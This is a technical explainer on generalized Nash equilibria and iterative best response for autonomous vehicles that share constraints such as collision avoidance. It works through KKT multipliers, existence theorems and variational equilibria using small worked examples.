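# Generalized Nash equilibria and iterative best response for autonomous agents that share constraints

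## Planning when each agent's options depend on the others

A generalized Nash equilibrium is a joint plan in which no decision-maker can do better by switching alone to another plan that the others' choices allow. It differs from an ordinary Nash equilibrium in that each decision-maker's options depend on what the others choose. Economists introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe markets. Engineers have since applied it to communication networks, pollution control and, more recently, vehicles and robots, which cannot occupy the same place at the same time.

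A car on a motorway ramp and a car in the lane beside it may both be heading for the same gap. In a common design, one module in the ramp car forecasts where the other cars will go, and a second plans a path around those forecasts as if the other cars would not react. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, call this a pipeline and argue that it makes cars too cautious and in some cases unsafe. The lane car's motion depends partly on what the ramp car does. In dense traffic there may be no large enough gap, and then, as *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) points out, a car can merge only if somebody in the lane yields. A forecast that ignores the merging car's influence leaves out this yielding, so the planner finds no safe path and the car waits. Roboticists call this the frozen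 robot problem.

*ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) reports how often a car froze in one simulated merge. The car had to join a highway from a ramp, with three other cars already on the highway. Each planner was tested from 100 slightly different starting positions, with six seconds for each run. With a pipeline planner that assumed every other car would keep its speed and direction, the ramp car froze in 85% of the runs and had to let all three pass. With a planner that computed all the cars' paths together as a game, it merged between two of them in 96% of the runs. The 85% is not a general failure rate for pipeline planners, because constant speed is about the crudest forecast available and a planner with a better one would presumably freeze less often.

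The same split can also end in a collision. On 14 February 2016, a Google self-driving car in California moved out to get around sandbags in its lane and hit the side of a city bus. The car was travelling at 2 mph and the bus at 15 mph, according to DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus*. AP (2016) reported that Google said its software had predicted that the bus would yield, and the human test driver had assumed the same. Google also wrote, in a passage reprinted by The Robot Report, that the bus driver probably assumed the car would stay put. There would have been no collision if both sides had expected the bus to yield, or if both had expected the car to stay put.

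Replacing the forecast with an assumption that others will make way does not help much. Fisac and colleagues describe earlier planners that did roughly this by modelling the human driver as someone who takes the car's future path as given and adapts to it. The car's resulting behaviour could be undesirably aggressive.

### Players, costs and best responses

Better forecasting leads to a regress, because a good forecast of the bus driver has to include the bus driver's forecast of the car. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem* (2015), describe the same regress among car makers, in which General Motors has to anticipate Ford, which is anticipating General Motors, and so on. In 1950, John Nash avoided the regress by looking for a set of choices at which all the forecasts are correct.

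A player is anyone or anything that makes a choice, here car A in the lane and car B on the ramp. A strategy is one complete choice, here either to go or to yield. A player's cost is a number attached to each combination of strategies, which the player tries to keep low. (Economists more often use payoffs, which players try to make high, but only the sign differs.) Suppose the cost is the number of seconds lost, with a crash counted as 100. Each cell lists A's cost first.

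| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 100, 100 | 0, 2 |
| A yields | 2, 0 | 6, 6 |

A best response is the strategy with the lowest cost when the other players' strategies stay fixed. If B goes, A's cost is 100 for going and 2 for yielding, so its best response is to yield. If B yields, A's cost is 0 for going and 6 for yielding, so its best response is to go. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. The table has two, one with A in front and one with B in front. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either car could save six seconds by going. It still happens when each car forecasts that the other will go and plans around that forecast. When each forecasts that the other will yield, both go, as in the bus accident.

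Planning is easier when one option is best whatever the other agents do. In a merging example from Lin and Tian (2025), *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, one car's payoff from yielding is 2 if the other car merges early and 5 if it merges late, compared with 1 and 3 from accelerating. Yielding is better either way, so the first car could plan without forecasting what the other will do. Lin and Tian note that such dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic.

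### Constraints and their prices

A constraint is a condition that a strategy must meet even when violating it would be more attractive. Facchinei and Kanzow's survey *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2007) illustrates this with a game small enough to solve by hand. The game can be read as two agents sharing a link of capacity 1. They choose amounts x1 and x2, with x1 + x2 at most 1. The first agent's cost is (x1 − 1)², which is lowest at x1 = 1, and the second agent's is (x2 − 1/2)², which is lowest at x2 = 1/2. These two ideal amounts add up to 1.5, which exceeds the link's capacity.

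Suppose x2 is fixed at 0.3. The first agent can then take at most 0.7, and because its cost falls all the way up to that limit, its best response is 0.7, at a cost of 0.09. If the capacity rose from 1 to 1.01, the agent could take 0.71 and its cost would drop to 0.0841. That is a reduction of 0.0059 for 0.01 of extra capacity, or about 0.6 per unit. The constraint's multiplier is this rate for a very small increase in capacity, which here is exactly 0.6. It measures how much a little more capacity would be worth to this agent. If the second agent took nothing, the first could take its ideal amount of 1. More capacity would then be worth nothing to it, so the multiplier would be zero.

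The KKT conditions, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, put the same reasoning into a form that a computer can solve. For the first agent, with x2 = 0.3 and λ as the multiplier, they are:

- 2(x1 − 1) + λ = 0
- x1 + 0.3 ≤ 1
- λ ≥ 0
- λ(x1 + 0.3 − 1) = 0

The first line balances the slope of the agent's own cost function against the constraint's multiplier λ. The second keeps the agent's choice within capacity, and the third requires λ to be nonnegative. The fourth allows λ to be positive only when the constraint is tight. If λ = 0, the first line gives x1 = 1, which violates the second. So λ must be positive, the fourth line gives x1 = 0.7, and the first then gives λ = 0.6.

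The second agent has its own version of these conditions. When x1 = 0.7, its best response is 0.3, with a multiplier of 0.4. Each amount is therefore a best response to the other, so the pair (0.7, 0.3) is a generalized Nash equilibrium. The shared capacity limit has two multipliers, one in each agent's problem.

In a problem as well behaved as this one, any solution of the KKT conditions is a true best response. This isn't guaranteed in collision avoidance, because a car can often pass an obstacle on either side. A path that satisfies the conditions may be the best on its own side of the obstacle but worse than a path on the other side.

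### Plans that unfold over time

A real car chooses a whole trajectory rather than a single action like "go". In the ALGAMES simulations, each car has two controls, acceleration and turning rate, and a plan sets both for 40 time steps covering three seconds, so a strategy is a list of about eighty numbers. Such a list is called an open-loop plan because the planner fixes all the controls in advance. An example is "accelerate at 1 m/s² for one second, then hold speed". A rule such as "accelerate while the gap ahead exceeds 20 metres" is not open-loop, because the car's acceleration depends on what its sensors detect along the way.

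An equilibrium in open-loop plans is a set of trajectories, one per car, each of which is a best response to the others' whole trajectories from the same starting position. These plans don't respond to events, so if a bus fails to slow down as expected, the car's plan stays the same. The usual remedy is receding-horizon planning, also called model predictive control. The car computes a plan a few seconds long, carries out only the beginning, observes where everyone now is, and plans again. Replanning lets the car react to events even though no single plan contains a reaction. Le Cleac'h and colleagues replanned a three-car merge 69 times a second on average.

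Each plan still treats the other cars' paths as fixed sequences, so the planner cannot consider a move meant to change what another driver does next, such as edging forward to see whether the car behind eases off. Fisac and colleagues think this matters little over less than a second but a good deal over several seconds. Their planner makes detailed half-second plans and guides them with the solution of a coarser five-second game in which the drivers react to each other.

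### Coupling through costs and through constraints

In the table of the two cars, a crash had a high cost, but both cars could always choose to go, so they affected each other only through their costs. If we instead forbid the cell in which both go, A can still go or yield when B yields, but can only yield when B goes. B's choice now determines which options A has, so a constraint couples the cars.

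The two forms give each car the same best responses with the numbers above, but they can differ when the costs change. Suppose car A is in such a hurry that its cost of yielding to B rises from 2 to 150. Under the original table, A's best response to "B goes" is now to go as well, since the crash costs it only 100. Under the constraint, A must still yield when B goes, however high its cost of yielding.

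Distance between cars is a continuous example, and Le Cleac'h and colleagues handle it with both a constraint and a cost. Each car has a circle around it, and the constraint is that no two circles may overlap, so with a radius of 1 metre the centres must stay at least 2 metres apart. Each car's cost also includes a penalty for being close to others, which starts at a chosen distance and grows with the square of the intrusion. If it starts at 5 metres with a weight of 1, the penalty is 1 at a separation of 4 metres and 4 at 3 metres. At 1 metre, where the cars have already collided, it is still only 16, so a finite penalty alone does not rule out a collision. Fisac and colleagues put safety into the reward that each vehicle maximises, so their cars interact only through costs. Such planners can keep cars apart by making the penalty very large, but Le Cleac'h and colleagues warn that large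 penalties cause numerical trouble and leave a trade-off between efficient paths and avoiding collisions.

When agents share constraints, the choices each one is allowed to make can depend on what the others choose. A game with this feature is called a generalized Nash equilibrium problem (GNEP). In an ordinary Nash game, each player's set of strategies does not depend on anyone else, and any combination of permitted strategies is a permitted outcome. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a driver, who can drive on the left or the right whatever others do, though the consequences depend on what they do. On the shared link, by contrast, the first agent may take 0.7 if the second takes 0.3, and the second may take 0.5 if the first takes 0.5, but 0.7 and 0.5 together exceed the capacity.

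### From markets to vehicles

Debreu gave the first formal statement in *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (1952), which considered social systems where each agent's available choices depend on the actions of all the others. He wrote it largely as preparation for *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954). Arrow and Debreu needed it because a shopper can buy only what the household budget allows, and that budget depends on wages and prices that other people's decisions help set. In *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965), Rosen then studied games in which each player's payoffs and constraints may both depend on everyone's strategy. According to Facchinei and Kanzow, almost all work on the subject was by economists and game theorists until about 1990. Engineering uses followed, including Robinson's combat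 models of 1993 and Scotti's work on structural design. Dreves and Gerdts applied the idea to controlling autonomous cars in 2018, and ALGAMES followed in 2021.

Some game theorists doubted that a problem in which each player's options depend on the others' choices is a game. Ichiishi objected in a 1983 book that each player has to know the others' strategies to know which of its own are feasible, so nobody can move first and simultaneous moves might break the rules. He called it a "pseudo-game", useful only as a tool for proving theorems. Facchinei and Kanzow think this too narrow, and one of their replies comes from telephone engineering. Broadband signals on neighbouring wires interfere, so the power that one wire needs to reach its required data rate depends on the power in the others. Engineers treat each wire as a player that minimises its own power, but they compute the equilibrium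 centrally and set the power levels themselves, so the question of who moves first doesn't arise.

A car that computes paths for all the vehicles around it is in a similar position while it is computing. Once it starts to move, it controls only its own path, and Ichiishi's objection partly applies again. The other drivers have not seen the calculation, so the constraint will hold only if their choices happen to be compatible with the car's path.

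## The formal problem and when a solution exists

Whether separately chosen plans turn out to be compatible depends on how the players' options fit together, and stating that exactly takes some notation. Player i chooses a strategy xᵢ, which may be a single number or a long list, and x₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of all the other players. Player i has a cost θᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ). It also has a feasible set Xᵢ(x₋ᵢ), which contains the strategies still open to it when the others play x₋ᵢ. Its problem is:

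- minimise θᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) over all xᵢ in Xᵢ(x₋ᵢ)

A GNEP consists of one such problem for each player, and a solution has to solve all of them at once. The joint best-response map S takes a joint strategy x to the set S(x) of joint strategies in which every player has switched to a best response to x. This set may be empty, or it may have several members if some strategies tie for the lowest cost. A joint strategy x* is a generalized Nash equilibrium (GNE) if it belongs to S(x*), that is, if it is a fixed point of S.

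On the shared link of capacity 1, with costs (x1 − 1)² and (x2 − 1/2)², the pair (0.7, 0.3) is one equilibrium. To find the rest, Facchinei and Kanzow write down both best responses in full:

- S1(x2) = 1 if x2 ≤ 0, and 1 − x2 if x2 ≥ 0
- S2(x1) = 1/2 if x1 ≤ 1/2, and 1 − x1 if x1 ≥ 1/2

Each agent takes its ideal amount if there is room and otherwise takes whatever is left. (The case x2 ≤ 0 arises because the game allows negative amounts.) The link must be full at an equilibrium, because otherwise both agents would take their ideal amounts, which add up to 1.5. So every equilibrium has the form (a, 1 − a). The amount a is a best response for the first agent exactly when a is at most 1, and 1 − a is a best response for the second exactly when a is at least 1/2. The equilibria are therefore the pairs (a, 1 − a) with a between 1/2 and 1. At (1/2, 1/2) the second agent has its ideal amount and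 no cost, while the first has a cost of 0.25. These costs are swapped at (1, 0).

The equilibrium gap measures how far a joint strategy that meets the constraints is from being an equilibrium. It is the total amount by which the players could reduce their costs if each, acting alone, moved to its best allowed strategy, and it is zero at a GNE. Suppose both agents take 0.3. The first could move to 0.7 and cut its cost from 0.49 to 0.09, and the second could move to 0.5 and cut its cost from 0.04 to 0, so the gap is 0.44. In *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026) present a planner that minimises an estimate of this gap. To save time, it compares each plan with a random sample of alternatives. The sample can miss the best alternative, so the estimate may be zero at a joint plan that is not an equilibrium.

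### Who has to obey the constraint

A player-specific constraint involves other players' strategies but binds only one player. *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint* (Braouezec and Kiani, 2021) gives an example in which two players each pick a number between 0 and 1 and want their own number to be as low as possible. The first player must keep the total at or below 1, and the second must keep it at or above 1/2. The first player picks 0 whatever the second does, so the second must pick 1/2, and the only equilibrium is (0, 1/2).

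If both agents must respect both limits, the constraints are shared, meaning they appear identically in every player's problem. The pair (1/2, 0) then becomes an equilibrium too, because the first agent may no longer drop to 0 when the second contributes nothing. So does every other way of splitting 1/2 between them. Braouezec and Kiani prove that sharing the players' individual constraints in this way never removes an equilibrium and sometimes adds new ones. Sharing has this effect because it only narrows what players may switch to and always leaves their equilibrium strategies available.

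Traffic has both player-specific and shared constraints. A racing rule that makes only the overtaking car responsible for avoiding contact is player-specific, whereas planners usually treat a minimum distance as shared. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) gives an example with three racing cars. Car 1 has a lane to itself, car 2 is behind car 3 in the other lane, and the condition x2 ≤ x3 on their final positions appears in all three cars' problems. Car 1 cannot influence either position, so the condition does not restrict it. The condition does restrict the other two, so car 2 may not run through car 3 and car 3 may not fall back behind car 2.

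Much more theory exists for a narrower class, jointly convex problems. A set is convex if the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. A GNEP is jointly convex if each player's cost is convex in its own strategy and all the feasible sets come from one closed convex set of joint strategies. Wei (2020), in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, describes each player's feasible set as a slice of this joint set, taken at the others' current strategies. The shared link qualifies because the pairs with x1 + x2 ≤ 1 form a half-plane, which is closed and convex. Facchinei and Kanzow consider joint convexity a strong assumption, likely to hold in practice only when the shared constraints are linear.

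Collision avoidance is a shared constraint, but it is not convex. Suppose two robots on a line, at positions p1 and p2, must stay at least 2 metres apart. The position pairs (p1, p2) = (2, 0) and (−2, 0) both satisfy this, but at their midpoint, (0, 0), the robots collide. Naidja and colleagues combine collision avoidance, road boundaries and the cars' dynamic limits into one shared constraint, and their problem is also non-convex. The racing condition x2 ≤ x3 is linear and avoids this difficulty, but only because it fixes in advance which car is in front.

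### Trajectories and local equilibria

When the strategies are whole trajectories, the same definition applies with more bookkeeping. Zhu and Borrelli (2024), in *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach*, write it out for racing cars. Let s(t) list the positions, speeds and other state variables of all the cars at step t, and let uᵢ(t) be car i's controls at that step. With a horizon of T steps, the problem has three parts:

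- Dynamics: s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t)), where u(t) lists all the cars' controls
- Car i's cost: Jᵢ = ℓᵢ(s(0), uᵢ(0)) + … + ℓᵢ(s(T−1), uᵢ(T−1)) + Lᵢ(s(T))
- Constraints: C(u₁, u₂, …) ≤ 0, where uᵢ is car i's whole control sequence

The stage cost ℓᵢ is added at every step, and the terminal cost Lᵢ depends on the final states of all the cars. C contains both constraints on individual cars and constraints that couple them.

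C can be written without the states because the starting state and the controls determine them. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s, each step lasts one second, and a change in speed takes effect in the next step. If the car raises its speed by a m/s in the first step, it has travelled 10 metres after one step and 20 + a metres after two. A second car that starts 6 metres ahead at the same speed and raises its speed by b m/s in the first step is 26 + b metres from the first car's starting point after two steps. Requiring a gap of at least 5 metres after two steps then gives a − b ≤ 1, a shared linear constraint on the two cars' controls, like the capacity limit on the link.

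Let Uᵢ(u₋ᵢ) be the control sequences that satisfy C when the other cars follow u₋ᵢ. A joint plan u* that satisfies C is an open-loop GNE if, for every car i,

- Jᵢ(uᵢ*, u₋ᵢ*) ≤ Jᵢ(uᵢ, u₋ᵢ*) for all uᵢ in Uᵢ(u₋ᵢ*)

It is a local GNE if this holds only for sequences uᵢ close to uᵢ*.

The two robots show that a local GNE need not be a GNE. Let robot 1 have the cost (p1 − 1)² and robot 2 the cost p2², so their ideal positions are 1 and 0. At (−2, 0), robot 1's cost is 9. It may not move closer to robot 2, and moving further away raises its cost, so no small move helps it. Robot 2 is already at its ideal position, so the pair is a local GNE. But robot 1's cost would be only 1 at position 2, on the other side of robot 2, so (−2, 0) is not a GNE.

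At a local equilibrium, a plan need not be a best response. A car could follow a slow vehicle for the whole horizon even though passing it was permitted and would have served the car's objective better. This matters while a car is still choosing which side of an obstacle to take, but it may not matter much once the car has committed to one. Guarantees are nevertheless usually local. Naidja and colleagues point out that augmented Lagrangian solvers such as ALGAMES guarantee only local convergence to points that satisfy first-order conditions. The same scene may also have several local equilibria, and *MultiNash-PF* (2024) presents a method designed to compute more than one of them.

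### When an equilibrium exists

The classical existence theorem comes from Arrow and Debreu's work of the 1950s. Facchinei and Kanzow give it in a version that Ichiishi simplified. If the costs are continuous, a GNE exists under these conditions:

- Each player i has a nonempty, convex, closed and bounded set Kᵢ.
- As long as every player stays within its own Kᵢ, each feasible set Xᵢ(x₋ᵢ) is nonempty, closed and convex, and lies inside Kᵢ.
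- Xᵢ(x₋ᵢ) varies continuously with x₋ᵢ.
- Each player's cost is quasi-convex in its own strategy.

A cost is quasi-convex if, for every threshold, the strategies whose cost is at or below it form a convex set. When a strategy is a single number, this rules out two separate dips with a hump between them. The feasible sets are continuous if they are both upper and lower semicontinuous. Upper semicontinuity means that when the others' strategies change slightly, no option appears far from the existing ones. Lower semicontinuity means that every existing option still has a close substitute after such a change.

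The proof applies a fixed-point theorem to the joint best-response map. Convexity makes each player's set of best responses convex. The continuity conditions ensure that the limit of any convergent sequence of best responses is also a best response. Bongarti and Hintermüller (2025) stress in *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems* that this limit property depends on lower semicontinuity.

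An equilibrium can fail to exist when one agent's feasible set changes abruptly with another agent's choice, even if all the costs and feasible sets are convex. Suppose two robots choose positions between 0 and 1. Robot 2 can choose any position when robot 1 is exactly at 0, but a gate holds it at 0 as soon as robot 1 moves away. Robot 1's cost is lowest at robot 2's position, and robot 2's cost is lowest at 1. If robot 1 is at 0, robot 2 goes to 1, so robot 1's best response is to follow. If robot 1 is anywhere else, robot 2 must be at 0, so robot 1's best response is to return to 0. There is therefore no equilibrium.

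Bongarti and Hintermüller call lower semicontinuity rarely easy to verify in settings such as control problems governed by partial differential equations, but Facchinei and Kanzow find that it reduces to reasonably mild conditions when the feasible sets are described by ordinary inequalities. Jointly convex problems don't need this check. Rosen proved in 1965 that an equilibrium exists if the joint set is convex, closed and bounded and each player's cost is continuous, and convex in that player's own strategy. The shared link meets these conditions once we also require both amounts to be nonnegative.

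A narrow track violates most of the theorem's conditions. On a track 5 metres wide with two cars that are each 2 metres wide, the follower can pass on the left only if the leader's centre is at least 3 metres from the left edge, and on the right only if it is at most 2 metres from that edge.

Convexity is the first condition to fail. If the leader is 3 metres from the left edge, the follower could finish 6 metres behind it on the same line, or pass it and finish 6 metres ahead, 1 metre from the edge. The average of these two positions is level with the leader and 2 metres from the edge, so the cars' centres would be only 1 metre apart and the cars would overlap.

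Continuity fails as it did at the gate. When the leader is at exactly 3 metres, the follower has one line past it, but at 2.99 metres that line is blocked and no similar plan is available. Quasi-convexity is also doubtful, because a penalty for being close to the leader makes the follower's cost low well behind the leader, high near it and low again well ahead of it.

The feasible set can also be empty. A car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If the leader's plan leaves it stopped across the track 15 metres ahead, the follower has no plan that avoids contact.

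Braouezec and Kiani construct a game in which empty feasible sets rule out any equilibrium. Each agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and prefers lower numbers. An agent may pick anything from 0.5 to 1 if all the others are at 0.9 or above, and otherwise has no permitted choice. When everyone is at 0.9, each agent's best response is to drop to 0.5, which leaves the others with no permitted choice. Once the agents share the constraints, each must also leave the others a permitted choice, so all of them have to stay at 0.9 or above, and everyone choosing 0.9 is an equilibrium. The equivalent on a track would be a leading car that must also leave the car behind it a way to avoid a crash.

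The bounds are the only condition of the theorem that vehicles easily meet, because their steering and acceleration have limits. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee an equilibrium on the narrow track, but one may still exist. For example, the two robots that must stay 2 metres apart have an equilibrium at (2, 0), although their constraint is not convex.

Potential games give another way to prove that an equilibrium exists. In these games, one common function falls whenever a player's move lowers that player's own cost. Wei notes that an ordinary game of this kind has an equilibrium if the common function is continuous and the strategy sets are closed and bounded, even if the players' costs are not convex. The same argument works with shared constraints. At the allowed joint strategy where the common function is lowest, no player can lower their own cost by making an allowed move alone,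 because that move would lead to another allowed joint strategy with an even lower value.

Zhu and Borrelli's objection that potential games cannot represent direct competition between racing cars seems too strong for open-loop plans. In the three-car race, car 1's cost is x2 − x1 + v1²/2, where v1 is its speed, so the cost rewards finishing ahead of car 2. But x2 stays fixed while car 1 optimises, so the sum of vᵢ²/2 − xᵢ over the three cars works as the common function. The objection does apply to directly opposed costs that do not split into one part for each car.

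*Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Difference Games with Coupled Affine Inequality Constraints* (2026) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for an open-loop GNE in games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and linear coupling constraints.

An equilibrium can be hard to compute even when it is known to exist and each player's own problem is convex. Let F(x) be the vector of slopes of each player's cost in its own strategy, which is (2x1 − 2, 2x2 − 1) on the shared link. Let X(x) be the set of joint strategies in which each player picks from its own feasible set, given the others' strategies in x. With differentiable costs, an equilibrium is then a point x* in X(x*) such that F(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ 0 for every y in X(x*), which means that no permitted change lowers anyone's cost to first order. If X were a fixed set, this would be a variational inequality, a standard problem with many solution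 methods. Because the set depends on the unknown x*, the problem is instead a quasi-variational inequality. At (0.7, 0.3) the set is x1 ≤ 0.7 and x2 ≤ 0.3, but at (0.6, 0.4) it is x1 ≤ 0.6 and x2 ≤ 0.4, so the set changes as a method moves towards a solution. Facchinei and Kanzow judged in 2007 that no available method for quasi-variational inequalities was an efficient and robust tool for GNEPs. In a jointly convex problem one can use the fixed joint set instead, but this finds only the variational equilibria and misses any others.

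### Ichiishi's objection and the replies

In his 1983 book, Ichiishi gave a simplified existence theorem but dismissed the problem as a pseudo-game because simultaneous moves might break the constraint. Krawczyk (2006), in *Numerical solutions to coupled-constraint (or generalised Nash) equilibrium problems*, reports that mainstream economists rarely referred to the topic after this remark. He also finds the remark nearly self-contradictory, since Ichiishi granted that the concept helps to prove existence in applied settings.

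Facchinei and Kanzow first reply that the model can describe and explain. An equilibrium can describe a situation that lasts once reached, without showing how the players got there. If the two agents already take 0.7 and 0.3, each can see what the other is using, and neither has a reason to change.

They also defend its use in designing rules. Besides the telephone lines, they cite the Kyoto Protocol, under which a country could earn emission credits by investing in cleaner technology abroad. Investments by others on a country's territory limit its own choices, because its net emissions cannot fall below zero. Solving the game helps to judge whether such a scheme is worthwhile, and this use does not require assuming that governments move simultaneously.

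Their remaining reply is that some mechanism may keep the players within the constraint. In Krawczyk's version, an "umpire", such as a regulator, charges players for violations at a rate set by the constraint's multiplier. On the shared link, suppose each agent may choose any amount but pays 0.5 per unit by which the total exceeds 1. This is an ordinary Nash game, and its only equilibrium is (3/4, 1/4). At that point, either agent would save at most 0.5 per unit by taking more, so neither gains by exceeding the limit and nobody pays the charge. The umpire needs to observe only the total, not who caused the excess, but has to know both agents' costs to set the right rate.

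Braouezec and Kiani distinguish this kind of outside enforcement from agreements that the players keep voluntarily. Traffic has some of both, through law and ordinary courtesy, but no outside authority announces a price during a merge that lasts a few seconds.

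## Why there are many equilibria, and how multipliers select among them

For the two agents on the shared link, every pair (a, 1 − a) with a between 1/2 and 1 is an equilibrium. If an umpire imposes a penalty of 0.5 per unit of excess, only (3/4, 1/4) remains an equilibrium. The pairs differ in their multipliers, which also explain where the 0.5 comes from.

At (a, 1 − a), the first agent's KKT condition 2(x1 − 1) + λ1 = 0 gives λ1 = 2 − 2a. The second agent's condition 2(x2 − 1/2) + λ2 = 0 gives λ2 = 2a − 1.

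| Equilibrium | λ1 | λ2 | First agent's cost | Second agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| (3/4, 1/4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The two multipliers always add up to 1, so the value of a determines how the agents divide the burden of the capacity limit. At a = 1 the second agent carries all of it, and at a = 1/2 the first agent does.

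### Why the equilibria form a line

When the link is full, the KKT conditions of the two agents contain four equations in the four unknowns x1, x2, λ1 and λ2:

- 2x1 − 2 + λ1 = 0
- 2x2 − 1 + λ2 = 0
- x1 + x2 − 1 = 0, from the first agent's problem
- x1 + x2 − 1 = 0, from the second agent's problem

The last two equations are the same, so only three are distinct, and one unknown remains free. If each agent had its own limit instead, say x1 ≤ 0.7 and x2 ≤ 0.3, the last two equations would differ and the solution would be a single point.

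The repetition also appears in the Jacobian, the matrix that lists the slope of each equation with respect to each unknown. Its last two rows are both (1, 1, 0, 0), so the matrix is singular and the unknowns can move in some direction while all four equations continue to hold. In this example, x1 rises by any amount d, x2 falls by d, λ1 falls by 2d, and λ2 rises by 2d.

Facchinei, Fischer and Piccialli (2007), in *Generalized Nash equilibrium problems and Newton methods*, prove that this happens well beyond the example. Suppose at least two players share a constraint that is tight at an equilibrium, and every tight constraint has a positive multiplier for each player it binds. Suppose also that the equations are independent once the repeated ones are removed, and that each player's own tight constraints are independent. Then the equilibrium is not isolated, meaning that others lie arbitrarily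 close to it. These conditions normally make a problem easy, and Facchinei and Kanzow remark that it is difficult to think of a better-behaved GNEP. The result also causes trouble for Newton's method, which solves a linear system with this Jacobian at every step.

A game with a tight shared constraint can have a single equilibrium rather than a line of them. In an example from Facchinei and colleagues, one player wants x as large as possible between 1 and 2, the other wants y to be 1/2, and both must keep xy at or below 1. The only equilibrium is (2, 1/2), where both players have their ideal values and xy is exactly 1.

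### One multiplier for everyone

A variational equilibrium is a GNE at which all players have the same multiplier on each shared constraint. On the shared link, 2 − 2a = 2a − 1 gives a = 3/4, so the variational equilibrium is (3/4, 1/4). The common multiplier is 1/2, which is the umpire's charge.

The name comes from the variational inequality F(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ 0, which must hold for every y in the fixed joint set. At (0.7, 0.3) the two slopes in F are −0.6 and −0.4. Moving 0.01 of capacity from the second agent to the first would lower the first agent's cost by about 0.006 and raise the second's by about 0.004, so (0.7, 0.3) violates the inequality. It is still a GNE because neither agent can make this transfer alone. At (3/4, 1/4) both slopes are −0.5, so a small transfer in either direction lowers one agent's cost by about as much as it raises the other's.

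Facchinei and Kanzow call variational equilibria "more socially stable" because they withstand this larger set of changes. This advantage seems limited when the agents cannot compensate each other. At (0.7, 0.3), the second agent would lose from the transfer, so it has no reason to agree to it.

When each agent's cost depends only on its own strategy, F contains the slopes of the total cost, and the variational equilibrium is the allowed joint strategy with the lowest total cost. *The Limits of “Fairness” of the Variational Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Hall, Dörfler and colleagues, 2025) proves this. On the shared link, the total cost is 0.125 at (3/4, 1/4), compared with 0.13 at (0.7, 0.3) and 0.25 at either end of the line.

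### Changing the units changes the selection

Suppose we double the second agent's cost to 2(x2 − 1/2)². Its best responses stay the same, because doubling a cost doesn't change which strategy minimizes it. The equilibria are therefore still the pairs (a, 1 − a) with a between 1/2 and 1. But the second agent's multiplier doubles to 4a − 2, and setting it equal to the first agent's multiplier, 2 − 2a, gives a = 2/3. The variational equilibrium moves from (3/4, 1/4) to (2/3, 1/3), even though neither agent's best responses have changed.

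Hall and colleagues prove in general that multiplying each player's cost by its own positive number, or adding a constant to it, never changes the set of GNEs. The variational equilibria are guaranteed to stay the same only if the multiplier is the same for every player. Selecting a variational equilibrium therefore assumes that one unit of cost means the same thing for every player.

Rosen built the choice of units into his definition. He gave each player a positive weight, and a GNE is a normalized equilibrium with weights r1, r2, … if r1λ1 = r2λ2 = … on each shared constraint. This is the same as multiplying each cost by its player's weight and then finding the variational equilibrium. (Some later authors use "normalized" only for the case of equal weights.) On the shared link the condition becomes r1(2 − 2a) = r2(2a − 1), which gives:

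- a = (2r1 + r2) / (2r1 + 2r2)

Equal weights give the first agent 3/4, and weights of 1 and 2 give it 2/3, as doubling the second agent's cost did. Weights of 9 and 1 give it 0.95, so a larger weight gives an agent more of the capacity. Every equilibrium strictly between the two ends of the line is normalized for some choice of weights. The ends are not, because one multiplier is zero there and no positive weight can make it equal to the other. With several shared constraints, weights may miss other equilibria too, because each agent has only one weight, so the ratio between the agents' multipliers must be the same on every constraint.

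Finding an equilibrium by minimising a common function involves the same choice. *A Shared-Constraint Approach* notes that in a potential game every variational equilibrium is a stationary point of that function, meaning that no small allowed change lowers it to first order.

That result, from *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012), applies to the shared link, where the sum of the two costs is a common function with its minimum at (3/4, 1/4). The first cost plus twice the second also falls whenever an agent's move lowers its own cost, but its minimum is at (2/3, 1/3).

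### The case for the variational equilibrium

In the economic argument, multipliers act as prices. Kulkarni (2019), in *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria*, imagines an administrator who charges for a shared resource. The administrator could bring about any GNE by charging each player its own multiplier, but charging different prices requires telling the players apart. If the players are anonymous, the administrator has to charge them all the same price and can bring about only a variational equilibrium.

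Requiring equal multipliers also has practical advantages. Three cars that must keep their distance over 40 time steps have 120 pairwise constraints, which gives 240 multipliers to find if each car in a pair has its own, or 120 if the two must be equal. More importantly, standard solvers for variational inequalities apply when the multipliers are equal. In the modelling software that *Solving equilibrium problems using extended mathematical programming* (2018) describes, adding one keyword switches from separate multipliers to equal ones. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) still considers only variational equilibria, on the grounds that GNEs in general are challenging to characterise and compute.

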